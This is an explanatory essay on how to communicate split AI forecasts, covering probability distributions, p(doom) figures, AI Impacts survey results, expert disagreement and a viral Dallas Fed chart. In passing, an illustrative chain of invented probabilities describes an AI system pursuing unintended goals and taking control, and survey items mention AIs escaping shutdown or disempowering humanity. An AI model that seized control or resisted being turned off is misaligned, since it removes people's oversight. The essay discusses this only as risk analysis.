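# Communicating AI forecasts in which utopia and catastrophe are both plausible

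## What a split forecast says and how it can be misheard

A person who forecasts the effects of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will often put real probability both on a world in which AI cures most diseases and makes nearly everyone rich and on a world in which it kills everyone or takes control away from people for good. In September 2025 an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, how likely he thought disaster was. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported his answer as a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* also reported a 75% chance that things go "really, really well". If he meant these figures literally, they leave no probability for a middling future.

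An *outcome distribution* is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, adding up to 100%. A *split forecast* gives substantial probability to both very good and very bad outcomes, however much it gives to those in between. Nobody has set a threshold for "substantial", but the probabilities usually given for AI outcomes are above any reasonable one. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for early work on neural networks, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

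A distribution is *bimodal* if it has two separate peaks with less probability between them. A split forecast need not be bimodal. For example, someone who gives 20% to each of five outcomes, from utopia to catastrophe, has put 40% on the two extremes, but their distribution has no peak.

### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster sorts the possible effects of AI into five outcomes, as some surveys of AI researchers do, and gives each a value and a probability.

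| Outcome | Value | Probability | Value × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | +100 | 45% | +45 |
| On balance good | +20 | 10% | +2 |
| Neutral | 0 | 5% | 0 |
| On balance bad | −20 | 10% | −2 |
| Extremely bad | −100 | 30% | −30 |

The probability-weighted mean, the sum of the last column, is +15. The closest outcome on the list is "on balance good", so a listener who hears only the mean will picture a mildly good future. But the forecaster gives that future a 10% chance and the two extremes a combined 75%. The median (the point with half the probability on each side) is +20, which creates the same impression. The mode, the most likely value, is +100. None of the three summaries shows the 30% chance of catastrophe.

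A very different forecast, with 75% on "on balance good" and 25% on "neutral", has the same mean of +15. Someone who believed it would have no reason to spend money on preventing a catastrophe. The original forecaster has a strong one, since any policy that moved ten percentage points from "extremely bad" to "neutral" would raise the mean from +15 to +25.

The mean also depends on the values assigned to the outcomes, which are about as contentious as the probabilities. If catastrophe is set at −200 instead of −100, the mean drops to −15 even though the probabilities are unchanged. So two people can agree on every probability in the table and still disagree about whether the forecast is optimistic or grim.

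Reporting only one extreme is also misleading. If there is a 30% chance of catastrophe and a 70% chance that little changes, giving up on AI would be sensible. The table above also has a 30% chance of catastrophe, but there, giving up on AI means giving up a 45% chance of utopia. Someone who hears only "30% catastrophe" can't tell which forecast is meant, and someone who hears only "45% utopia" can overlook the risk of catastrophe. A person comparing two policies may eventually need a mean, but needs the distribution first.

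Weather forecasters face this problem when they run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions to get a set of possible futures, called an ensemble. *Basic ensemble Products*, a guide from the European weather centre ECMWF, warns that every run may show an intense storm with gale-force winds, each in a different place, while the average of the runs shows a shallow depression and weak winds. The guide therefore advises users to look at the individual runs or the probabilities alongside the average.

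The average is an even worse guide to the two-peaked forecasts in *Bimodality in ensemble forecasts of 2 m temperature* (Bertossa, Hitchcock and colleagues, 2021). The paper counts a 50-run temperature forecast as bimodal if it has two peaks, at least five runs belong to each, and one peak is more than 1.18 times as high as the low point between them. In some regions, more than 30% of forecasts met these criteria. The peaks could be up to four times as high as the low point, which lay near the mean. In one example, from the Southern Ocean, the warmer peak is near the freezing point of water and may represent open sea, while the colder one may represent ice. Anyone who planned for the average temperature there would be planning for one of the less likely temperatures in the range.

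### When two tall bars are not two peaks

People can easily see bimodality where there is none. A commenter under *Various AI doom pathways and how likely they are*, on the forum LessWrong, objected to reading two peaks into a poll on AI risk. The two end categories had no outer limit while the two middle ones did, so the end categories would collect more answers whenever people were very uncertain.

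A bar chart can have two tall ends even when the underlying curve has a single peak in the middle. For example, a bell curve centred on zero has about 31% of its probability below −0.5 standard deviations, 19% between −0.5 and 0, 19% between 0 and 0.5, and 31% above 0.5.

Open-ended categories also make the mean depend partly on the analyst's choices. Vansteenberghe (2024), in *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts*, uses a survey in which economists spread probability over ranges of future euro-area inflation, the top range being "5% or more". Computing a mean requires an upper limit, and Vansteenberghe uses 10.62%, the highest inflation on record in the period. Vansteenberghe calls the placement of probability within the open range "the analyst's assumption and not the forecaster's report". "Extremely good" and "extremely bad" are also open ranges, and there is no record of past AI utopias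 from which to set a limit.

### One person in doubt, or two confident camps

Suppose 100 experts each estimate the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. The average is 50% if they are all unsure and answer 50%. It is also 50% if half are certain it won't happen and answer 0%, and the other half are certain it will and answer 100%.

Statisticians can separate the two cases. The variance (a measure of spread) of an averaged forecast equals the average variance of the individual forecasts, which reflects individual uncertainty, plus the variance of their means, which reflects disagreement. For a yes-or-no event with probability *p*, a single forecast has variance *p*(1 − *p*). Both groups of experts have a total variance of 0.25, but it comes entirely from individual uncertainty among the doubters and entirely from disagreement in the divided group. The averaged forecast alone doesn't show this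 difference.

In real panels, disagreement can grow with or without a rise in individual uncertainty. *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026) separates the two among inflation forecasters. When inflation forecasts were below the official target, the forecasters disagreed more while each stayed as confident as before. When forecasts were above the target, individual uncertainty and disagreement both rose.

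For AI the usual number is *p(doom)*, a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that definitions vary, with some including permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, and that there is no standard method for estimating it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists guesses of 0% from Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher and sceptic, about 50% from Hinton and the safety researcher Paul Christiano, and almost 100% from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy, two of the most pessimistic writers on the subject. Some people in the field are therefore unsure, while others are confident in one direction or the other. The same average could come from experts who are all unsure or from two confident camps, and policymakers should care which. If there are two confident camps, one is badly wrong, and it is useful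 to find out which. If the experts all share the same doubt, having them debate each other will probably not help much.

AI experts may not be as clearly divided into two camps as people sometimes suggest. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them and found two clusters of belief, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. But these are clusters of opinions that tend to go together, and Field linked two opinions at correlations as low as 0.25. On the statement that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly, answers on a five-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.32. Answers spread evenly over all five points would give 1.41, and two equal camps at opposite ends would give 2. So the experts disagreed a lot about this statement, but they don't appear to have split into two opposing camps.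 The survey's response rate was only 10%.

The public mostly hears from people who are confident of one outcome. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) contrasted the investor Marc Andreessen, who expects a techno-utopia, with "doomers" who are just as certain of the opposite. It described Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, as believing that AI will probably be great but that people must take care it doesn't destroy humanity. Listeners used to the two camps may well try to fit a speaker like Altman into one of them, and then conclude that he keeps changing sides.

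### Stories and numbers

There are two kinds of split forecast. A *scenario narrative* is a story of how one future could unfold, usually without a probability. A *probability-weighted forecast* states how likely each outcome is. The weather centre publishes both: small maps of every run, which it calls postage stamps, and maps of the probability that, say, the wind will exceed 10 metres per second. The centre treats all runs as equally likely, which gives the postage stamps an advantage over written scenarios. A reader of three written scenarios cannot assume that each has a one-in-three chance.

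Stories have a further problem, which is that detail makes them vivid and also makes them less likely. The probability that two things both happen is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Take a story with invented numbers:

- A company automates its own AI research by 2030 (60%).
- Governments then fail to agree on limits (70%, given the previous step).
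- The resulting system pursues goals that its makers did not intend (50%, given everything so far).
- It succeeds in taking control (40%, given everything so far).

The whole chain has a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 8.4%. Adding that the company is American (80%) and that the takeover starts with an attack on the power grid (30%) makes a better story but lowers its probability to 2%. An added detail can't raise the probability, and even a certain one only leaves it unchanged. ECMWF computes its combined probabilities by counting forecast runs, so if 30 of 50 runs show strong wind, no more than 30 can show both strong wind and high waves.

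If one catastrophe story has a 2% chance, catastrophe itself can be much more likely, since ten separate stories at 2% each would add up to 20%. The same holds for good outcomes. The philosopher John Hawthorne and his co-authors analyse an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They sort the ways humanity could survive, which they call "survival stories", by which premise fails. If each premise has a 60% chance of being true (again an invented figure), catastrophe has a 36% chance. Survival has 64%, of which 40 points come from stories where AI never becomes that powerful and 24 from stories where it does and people live anyway. Showing that one story of catastrophe or survival is far-fetched is therefore weak evidence of how likely either outcome is overall.

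A single percentage does not show how much the forecaster knows. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), illustrates this with a die that has a star on one side and might have stars on three more. Confidence that a star will come up should be 1/6, but the chance could be as high as 4/6. CSET argues that ignorance matters more than randomness in AI risk, and suggests reporting measures such as Belief and Plausibility, which for the die are 1/6 and 4/6. This seems right as a description of the problem, but readers already struggle with one number, and it is unclear whether most could use two.

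### Three mishearings

**Two possibilities heard as two contradictory claims.** The forecaster in the table can consistently say that AI may well bring utopia and may well bring catastrophe, because the two probabilities, 45% and 30%, add up to less than 100%. Someone who replies that AI can't do both has mistaken two possibilities for two predictions. The charge of contradiction would be fair if the forecaster had called both outcomes likely, meaning more than 50% probable, or had told investors that utopia was nearly certain and told legislators the same about disaster.

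**Readers can mistake one scenario for the prediction.** A reader may take the 2% story above as the author's view of what will happen and, when 2030 passes without an attack on the power grid, conclude that the author was wrong about AI in general. The opposite error is to trust a story to the end because its opening came true. ECMWF warns users of its weather forecasts against this, because the run that fits best in the first 12 hours is little help in predicting which run will be best beyond 48 hours. An AI story that gets its first year right deserves some added trust, but the weather case is a reason to add only a little.

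**A conditional or updated forecast can be misheard as a retraction.** A conditional forecast is a forecast of what happens if a stated action or event occurs. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if governments impose strict safety rules and 50% if they don't, and thinks the rules are as likely to pass as not. The overall chance is 30%. If the forecaster says "30%" on Monday and "10% if they pass" in an interview about the new rules on Tuesday, newspapers could easily report that the forecaster has backed down, although the forecast hasn't changed. Different definitions can create the same false impression. Axios gives Hinton's figure as 10% to 20% for extinction, while *The Economics of p(doom)* gives about 50% for "doom". Hinton may have changed his mind, but a broader definition could also account for at least some of the gap.

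Real updates to a forecast also cause problems. Richardson's thesis on ensemble weather forecasts describes how a new forecast sometimes introduces a scenario that no run in the previous one contained, and users can then lose confidence in the whole system. That reaction is reasonable, because a forecast that jumps from 0% to 20% was overconfident before, whereas a move from 30% to 20% on new evidence is a normal update. Several experiments have examined how often readers make these mistakes.

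### The case against expecting two peaks

This leaves open whether people should expect the future to be bimodal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that the idea of existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential) is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) calls a strong version of this view Dichotomy, on which the value of the future is very strongly bimodal and no action can move it out of the two clusters.

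Dichotomy matters for policy because, if it holds, the only thing worth doing for the long term is to shift probability from the bad cluster to the good one. Forethought offers a counterexample in which a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0% but make every future 5% worse. The expected value is 99% of the original without the government and 95% with it, but someone who followed a rule of minimising existential risk would still choose the government.

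Bostrom supports the two-cluster picture by arguing that extinction is all or nothing, and that many sufficiently good civilisations would drift towards the best possible one over time. Forethought doubts this drift because an immortal dictator could settle on almost any kind of society, and might know what is good but not care.

One way the future could fall between utopia and catastrophe is that different groups divide up its resources. If people who use them well end up with 30% of the stars, the future gets roughly 30% of its possible value, and any other percentage is possible too.

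The other argument is that someone who is unsure whether the future is bimodal should average over the possibilities, which puts more probability in the middle. For example, giving 50% credence to the table's forecast and 50% to a flat one, with 20% on each outcome, produces 32.5%, 15%, 12.5%, 15% and 25%. The middle three outcomes rise from 25% of the probability to 42.5%. The two peaks remain but are much lower, which is enough to counter a claim of *very strong* bimodality but not a milder one. Forethought concedes that worlds where Dichotomy is true could dominate the average if the best futures were far better in them. It replies that this reasoning would give even more weight to ever more extreme theories, without end.

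*Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction*, an undated personal essay, reaches a similar conclusion from expectations about AI itself. It gives four reasons:

- AI will probably improve gradually, so that weaker systems will already have changed the world, and on average made it more resilient, before any system could permanently disempower humanity.
- Intelligence is jagged. An AI can be a superhuman mathematician or scientist without being superhuman at everything else.
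- Getting AI to do what people want may be fairly easy, but humanity is unlikely to use it for the most ambitious moral projects, so the result falls short of utopia.
- People will find it easier to trade with AIs than many suppose.

The essay lists these with little defense. The first two seem to count mainly against sudden catastrophe, while the third adds outcomes just short of utopia. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) support giving weight to such outcomes. They separate surviving (avoiding a future of near-zero value) from flourishing (how good the future is, given survival) and argue that humanity is closer to the maximum on surviving than on flourishing. If the chance of survival were 80% and surviving futures were on average 10% as good as the best possible, most of the probability would be well away from both extremes.

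Much of this debate concerns value over cosmic timescales, while most people who quote a p(doom) are thinking about the next few decades. A future only 10% as good as the best possible one may still look like utopia to anyone alive today, in which case it belongs in the top row of the table. Someone could also accept every argument against two peaks and still make a split forecast, such as 20% on "extremely good" and 20% on "extremely bad".

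## A survey that asked AI researchers for probabilities of good and bad outcomes

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has been asking AI researchers about the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence, which it defines as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divide 100% among the five outcomes in the worked example above, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They have to assume that such machines will exist at some point, so every answer is a conditional forecast, and a researcher who doubts that anyone will ever build them can still put 30% on the worst outcome.

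The best documented round took place in October 2023. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had recently published at six leading venues for AI research. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. Respondents got $50. About 15% of those invited (2,778 people) took part, and 2,704 of them answered the five-outcome question.

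### Hope and fear in the same person

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that 64% of respondents gave some probability to both the best and the worst outcome. This is a weak test of a split forecast, since giving 1% to each outcome was enough to be counted. The figures with a 5% threshold are more informative. Of the 68% of respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% gave at least 5% to extremely bad outcomes. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least 5% to extremely good ones. Across all respondents, the median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%.

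Across the whole sample, 58% of researchers gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%. Net optimists who did so made up about 33% of the sample (48% of 68%), so more than half of the researchers who saw a substantial risk of catastrophe also thought a good outcome was likelier than a bad one. AI Impacts likewise wrote in its summary that high hopes and dire concerns usually go together. These results are also some evidence against the suspicion that only company leaders with something to sell express both views.

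Respondents also disagreed widely. Of those surveyed, 36% gave zero probability to at least one of the extremes, and answers to a separate question about extinction ranged from 0% to 100% (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). To show both the doubt and the disagreement, Grace and colleagues picked 800 answers at random and drew each as a thin vertical bar divided among the five outcomes, with the bars sorted from the most optimistic person to the most pessimistic. The chart takes a minute to understand, but it shows that many individual bars contain both extremes, which an average would not reveal.

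Most people see only a summary, usually a list of medians. The table gives the medians from the first AI Impacts survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and from a similar survey of 524 researchers that Zhang and colleagues ran in 2019.

| Outcome | 2016 median | 2019 median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 20% |
| On balance good | 25% | 27% |
| Neutral | 20% | 16% |
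| On balance bad | 10% | 10% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 2% |
| Total | 80% | 75% |

Neither column adds up to 100%, although AI Impacts told respondents that their answers had to, because each median was taken separately. If three people each put 100% on a different outcome, the median for every outcome is zero. Means do add up to 100%, but a few very high answers can raise them a lot, which is why the 2023 mean for extremely bad outcomes is almost twice the median.

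A median can also stay the same while the rest of the distribution changes. The median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but between 2022 and 2023 the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. AI Impacts expanded the survey from two venues to six between those two years, though Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the new venues held similar opinions to the others.

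These results describe opinion in 2023, which may have changed since. That year, 35% of respondents said that slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said faster progress would. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The questions differ, so this is only weak evidence of a shift.

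### From a spread to a headline

Reporters worked from the preprint that Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) posted in January 2024. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines were all variations on the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, for example, opens by reporting that leading AI scientists put the chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity" at 5%.

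There are several problems with this:

- The 5% is the middle answer in a very wide range. It is not a figure that the researchers agreed on, and 38% of them gave at least 10%.
- The extinction questions asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which is broader than everyone dying.
- One version of the question did mention losing control of AI, and its median was 10%.
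- Readers learn nothing about the good outcomes. The median for "extremely good" was 10%, twice the median for "extremely bad".

The last omission matters most for split forecasts. A reader of the Gizmodo headline could reasonably conclude that AI researchers are gloomy, even though two-thirds of those surveyed thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

Other coverage did somewhat better. IFLScience put the destruction of humanity in its headline, but the article quoted Grace and colleagues saying that most respondents gave weight to both extremes. Pillay's (2024) profile of Grace in TIME reported that views vary widely, but also said that researchers "all agree" on the need to prioritise AI safety research, although 70% of them wanted society to give it more priority.

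One sentence can report both sides: "Most AI researchers think advanced AI is likelier to turn out well than badly, and most also see at least a 5% chance of disaster." It is about as short as the headlines and uses only the 68% and 58% figures, but it is less exciting. The pressure to be exciting affects AI Impacts' own writing too. The results of the 2024 survey appear under the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with the subtitle "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which mentions the uncertainty and the danger but not the possible benefits.

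### Who answered

Of those who answered any question, 95% answered one of the three versions of the extinction question, and 97% answered the five-outcome question. Some critics thought that only a handful of people had answered the extinction questions. AI Impacts explains that each respondent got one of the three versions at random, so each version has fewer answers than the survey as a whole. Unconcerned people also did not leave in large numbers when they saw the subject, since 95% of those who started the survey reached the last page.

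Critics also called the 15% response rate low. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26% and an expected rate of around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A 15% rate is respectable by that comparison. But 85% of the researchers still didn't reply, and whether worried researchers were more likely to reply matters more than the rate itself.

AI Impacts thinks it would take a massive bias to produce its risk figures. For the median, that seems too strong. Of the respondents, 58% gave at least 5% to extremely bad outcomes and 42% gave less. If the first group were more than about 1.4 times as likely to reply as the second, which wouldn't be a massive bias, the true median would be below 5%. But the broader finding would hold even with a much larger bias. If researchers who gave at least 10% were three times as likely to reply as everyone else, their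 true share would be about 17% instead of 38%, still one in six.

The best evidence against a large bias is that respondents who told AI Impacts they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median for extinction or disempowerment, 5%, as the full sample. Only about 10% of respondents called the subject a particular interest of theirs. There may be bias in the other direction. People who took their first degree in Asia replied less often and gave higher medians for extinction, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys like these may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential.

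*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people who chose to attend an event on the subject at Harvard answered a similar extinction question. Before the event, their mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the AI researchers who got the original question. Self-selection probably explains much of the difference, though the event's organisers also changed the wording and offered ranges instead of letting people give any number.

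### How the wording changes the answer

When AI Impacts asked directly for the probability that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, the mean answer was 16.2%. The mean for "extremely bad" on the five-outcome question was only 9%. This is puzzling because extinction is one kind of extremely bad outcome, so one would expect the mean for "extremely bad" to be at least as high. The five-outcome question also assumes that high-level machine intelligence exists, which if anything should raise the answer.

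The most likely explanation is the layout of the questions. People who must divide 100% among five outcomes have to leave room for the good ones, whereas people asked for a single number think only about the disaster. The medians are 5% for both questions, so the difference comes from the people who gave high answers. If so, asking for the whole distribution lowers some of the most alarming figures, and p(doom), which people nearly always ask for on its own, is probably higher than it would be in a full list of outcomes.

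Wording can also produce results that break the rules of probability. One group of respondents gave the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or disempowerment, and another gave the chance that human inability to control AI causes it. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more probable, but its median estimate was 10%, compared with 5% for the first. Nobody answered both questions, but AI Impacts assigned the groups at random, so they shouldn't differ much. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine, as with the added detail described in the previous section.

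Answers about timing were even more sensitive to wording. The 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They gave the same chance that machines could do so for every occupation by 2116, 69 years later, although the two milestones are nearly the same. Asking for the probability by a given year, instead of the year by which the probability reaches a given level, doubled the expected wait for the first milestone from 17 years to 34.

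The largest wording effect comes from an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023), which AI Impacts discusses. They showed people the odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning (1 in 300,000), and then had them answer in "1 in X" odds. The resulting probabilities of extinction were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than under the usual prompt. A reduction of that size would turn 5%, or 1 in 20, into roughly 1 in 20 million.

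AI Impacts has three replies. First, someone who believes the chance is one in a million but feels they must enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Second, respondents who have thought a lot about the subject give answers similar to or slightly higher than those of other respondents, which is hard to explain if reflection makes people realise they meant something tiny. Third, AI Impacts knows of only one case in which the effect has appeared.

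The first reply seems strong for the AI Impacts survey, because it would take a lot of confused people to move the median from near zero to 5%. It is less persuasive for the general public. The experiment also changed both the format and the examples, so its results can't show which one mattered. A list of very rare events may make people more careful, or it may just suggest that a very small number is expected. Until someone tests the two changes separately, it isn't clear that "1 in X" is the more honest format.

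### Averaging people who disagree

Which experts are asked matters as much as the wording. In 2022 Karger and colleagues ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, and Grace and colleagues list its median estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters (people with excellent records on ordinary forecasting questions) gave 0.38%, specialists in nuclear and biological risk 2%, AI experts 3%, and specialists in existential risk generally 4.75%. The AI experts' median is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 10%.

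The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, then brought together 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The concerned group, all specialists, gave a median 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other after weeks of discussion.

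The simple average of the two figures is 10.06%, which is half of one group's estimate and 84 times the other's. Another common method, the geometric mean of the odds (the square root of their product), gives about 1.7%. Neither average necessarily matches the view of anyone in either group.

Whether a policy seems worthwhile can depend on which of the two averages is used. Suppose a rule would halve the chance of catastrophe and cost 1% as much as a catastrophe.

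| Whose probability | Chance of catastrophe | Benefit of the rule | Worth a cost of 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 20% | 10% | Yes |
| Sceptics | 0.12% | 0.06% | No |
| Simple average | 10.06% | 5.03% | Yes |
| Geometric average of odds | 1.7% | 0.85% | No |

The simple average favours the concerned group and the geometric mean favours the sceptics, and there is no agreed way to choose between them. A policymaker who is told only "experts say 10%" or only "experts say 1.7%" won't know that there was a choice of method. Someone who trusts both groups equally can reasonably adopt 10% as their own estimate, but it would be wrong to report that figure as what experts think.

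The Institute chose participants because they disagreed, so the project can't show how common either view is, and the AI Impacts survey suggests that many researchers are somewhere in between. The gap between the camps also depends on the question. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, including major falls in population and very low well-being, the sceptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%. A journalist could report that the same 22 people nearly agree or that the two groups' estimates differ 167-fold, depending on the question cited.

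### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They consider three ways of getting a probability. The first is to count past cases, as an insurer does with car accidents, but AI has never caused extinction or anything close to it. The second is to calculate from a well-tested theory, but no such theory of advanced AI exists. The third is subjective judgement, which deserves trust only if the person has a good record on similar questions.

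They doubt that anyone has such a record, because forecasting scores barely measure accuracy on rare events. The common Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). If an event has a 1-in-10,000 chance and a forecaster says 1%, they exaggerate the chance a hundredfold, but their expected score worsens by only about 0.0001. Saying 60% for an event with a 70% chance worsens it by 0.01, a hundred times as much. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent record and still exaggerate the chance of every rare disaster a hundredfold.

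This is a good argument against treating 5% as a measurement. It is weaker against forecasts of AI progress, which can eventually be checked against events. In a 2025 panel described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave it 30%. Mathematicians can check a proof, so the outcome can show which group forecast better. Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute that forecasting well on a question like this is a reason to trust someone more about extinction.

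AI Impacts replies that policy can't avoid guesses. A government deciding whether to speed up or regulate a technology is already relying on a guess about how large the benefits and harms will be, and the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated guess. AI Impacts adds that people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. The survey disproves this, however rough its percentages are. AI Impacts also concedes that the forecasts are not very reliable and that the right response to them is often more careful study.

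Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, is very concerned about existential risk from AI and strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about it, but she has more sympathy for their article than most people who share her concern do. She compares science to a court, which excludes rumours even when they are good evidence. Such rules let people with very different starting assumptions agree on results, but they are slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, about eighty years before there was anything like a scientific consensus. The main question is whether AI will leave that much time. If it won't, waiting for reliable probabilities amounts to treating the probability of catastrophe as zero, which is no better supported than 5%.

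Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that are compatible with a wide range of risk estimates and helpful even if the risk is negligible. This comes close to what planners call a robust policy, one that does acceptably well in every scenario considered, though it may be best in none. Their approach rules out measures that make sense only if the risk is high, such as tight restrictions on AI development, and people who believe the 20% figure will think it rules out too much. For someone looking for a robust policy, the range of answers is the most useful part of the AI Impacts survey, because it determines which scenarios the policy has to work in.

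## The Dallas Fed chart with one line to abundance and one to extinction

In June 2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, one of the twelve regional banks in the US central bank system (the Fed), published a short article by Mark Wynne, a vice president in its research department, and Lillian Derr, a research analyst there. *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* includes a chart that plots US gross domestic product (GDP) per person from 1870 to 2024 and draws four lines from there to 2050. The chart reached a wide audience but included no probabilities, whereas the AI Impacts survey collected thousands, of which most readers saw one.

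| Line | Assumption | GDP per person in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | Growth of about 1.9% a year, as since 1870 | About 60% above 2024 |
| Modest AI boost | AI adds 0.3 percentage points a year for ten years | About 3% above the trend line |
| Benign singularity | Machines learn to produce everything and scarcity ends | Off the top of the chart |
| Extinction | Machines overtake people, become malevolent and wipe them out | Zero |

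The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and begins to change the economy rapidly and unpredictably. Wynne and Derr call both singularity lines hypothetical and write that there is "little empirical evidence" for putting much weight on either. They think the modest boost is more reasonable, and describe its effect, a few thousand dollars per person by 2050, as "not trivial but not earth shattering".

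Many later accounts put the modest line at 2.1% growth, a boost of only 0.2 points. The article's text gives 0.3, but the difference is tiny by 2050. The choice of 0.3 matters more because it is the bottom of a range from Goldman Sachs economists, who estimated a boost of 0.3 to 3.0 points with a median of 1.5. Their median would leave GDP per person about 16% above trend in 2050, and their top figure about 34%. The chart has no line for either, which leaves a gap between a barely visible improvement and the end of scarcity and makes the possible futures look more polarised than the forecasts behind them.

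### What readers made of it

The sentence about "little empirical evidence" is in the article but not in its abstract, where Wynne and Derr write only that AI could enhance long-standing productivity gains or drastically alter the economy. People who shared only the chart also omitted that sentence.

In the autumn of 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, shared the chart, and the news site AIgazine found it striking that "the Fed is openly modeling" both exponential growth and catastrophic decline. Neither extreme line came from a model, and the Dallas Fed article carries the usual disclaimer that its views are not the Fed's. Thornhill's Financial Times column *Who's right about AI* also described a central bank modelling human extinction ("spoiler alert: GDP goes to zero"), but it went on to report the modest forecast and the doubts about the extremes.

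A worse misreading followed in February 2026, when a post on X described a Financial Times graphic, apparently a version of the same chart, as showing a 50% chance that humanity is wiped out and a 50% chance of abundance. gentic.news' *FT's AI Risk Chart Sparks Debate* (2026) repeated the figures and discussed how investors should adjust if the 50% was genuine. Nobody had estimated that figure. Someone had assumed that two of the chart's lines were equally likely and ignored the other two lines.

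The chart spread again that spring. According to Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures*, Jim Reid, Deutsche Bank's head of macro and thematic research, built a client note around it. Reid noted that it left out a scenario in which AI is "a damp squib", the investment bubble deflates and productivity hardly changes. Moneywise put extinction in its headline but told readers that the chart's real message was a small bump on a 150-year line, which is close to what Wynne and Derr wrote.

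*达拉斯联储AI预测图引争议* (2026), published on the Chinese business site Huxiu, drew nearly the opposite lesson. It quoted a joke that people would become gods, become ash or earn 0.2% more a year, and asked why the Fed's economists would sooner believe in extinction than draw the middle line a little steeper. It called the modest middle line a placebo for Wall Street and bureaucrats, and read the extinction line as a hint that economists must now include such risks in their assessments. In July, *AI's productivity gains are years away* (Rogelberg, 2026), a Fortune article about Reid's views, described the chart as "data" showing three outcomes for AI.

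### Whether the extreme lines belong on the chart

In *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, the political scientist Richey calls the extreme lines "stories with axes". Richey complains that they have no model, regression or even spreadsheet behind them, and that a central bank should restrain AI hype instead of adding to it.

The first complaint is fair, because GDP per person is undefined once there are no people. The zero at the end of the extinction line is only a drawing convention. If machines kept producing while the population collapsed, output per person would rise sharply before extinction, and the extinction line might look much like the abundance line. A drawn line also has to leave the trend at a particular date. Richey puts that date just after 2027, while the article says only that machines might overtake people in the near future.

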